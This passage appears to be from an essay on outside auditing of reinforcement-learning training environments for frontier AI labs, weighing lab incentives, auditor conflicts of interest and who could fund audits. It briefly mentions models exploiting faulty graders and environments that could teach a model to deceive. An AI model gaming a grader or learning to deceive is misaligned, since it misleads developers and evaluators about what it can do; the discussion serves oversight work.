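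Some safety researchers doubt that labs would learn much from outsiders. They argue that a lab already loses money when a model exploits a faulty grader, and that its engineers know their own systems better than an outsider could. Others reply that members of one team share blind spots however hard they search, and that companies with excellent security staff still pay outsiders to attack their networks. Both sides may be right about different flaws. Labs have a strong incentive to find loopholes that make training less effective, but much less incentive to find environments that make a model more capable and also teach it to deceive.

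Outside audits could also make test scores easier to interpret. An auditor with access to the training environments could check whether any of them resembled a published test, and could report the resemblance without revealing the environments. METR had no way to check this when it suspected that Claude's training had covered tasks similar to METR's own.

The auditor would have to avoid selling environments, or it would have a conflict of interest of its own. Mukherji, Mantravadi and colleagues at the data company Centific write that their company both builds and audits RL environments for frontier labs. They make a good case that such audits are needed, since a broken environment can produce an ordinary-looking score and lead a team to spend months fixing a model that was never the problem. But a company that sells environments is reviewing its own work when it audits them, and can win business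 by finding fault with a competitor's.

The company in the example would probably lose a lot of income by moving from sales to audits. Labs buy thousands of new tasks because each one can improve a model, whereas an audit needs only a sample. Few companies would make that change voluntarily, so nonprofits, government institutes, or evaluators paid by a common fund are more likely to audit environments.
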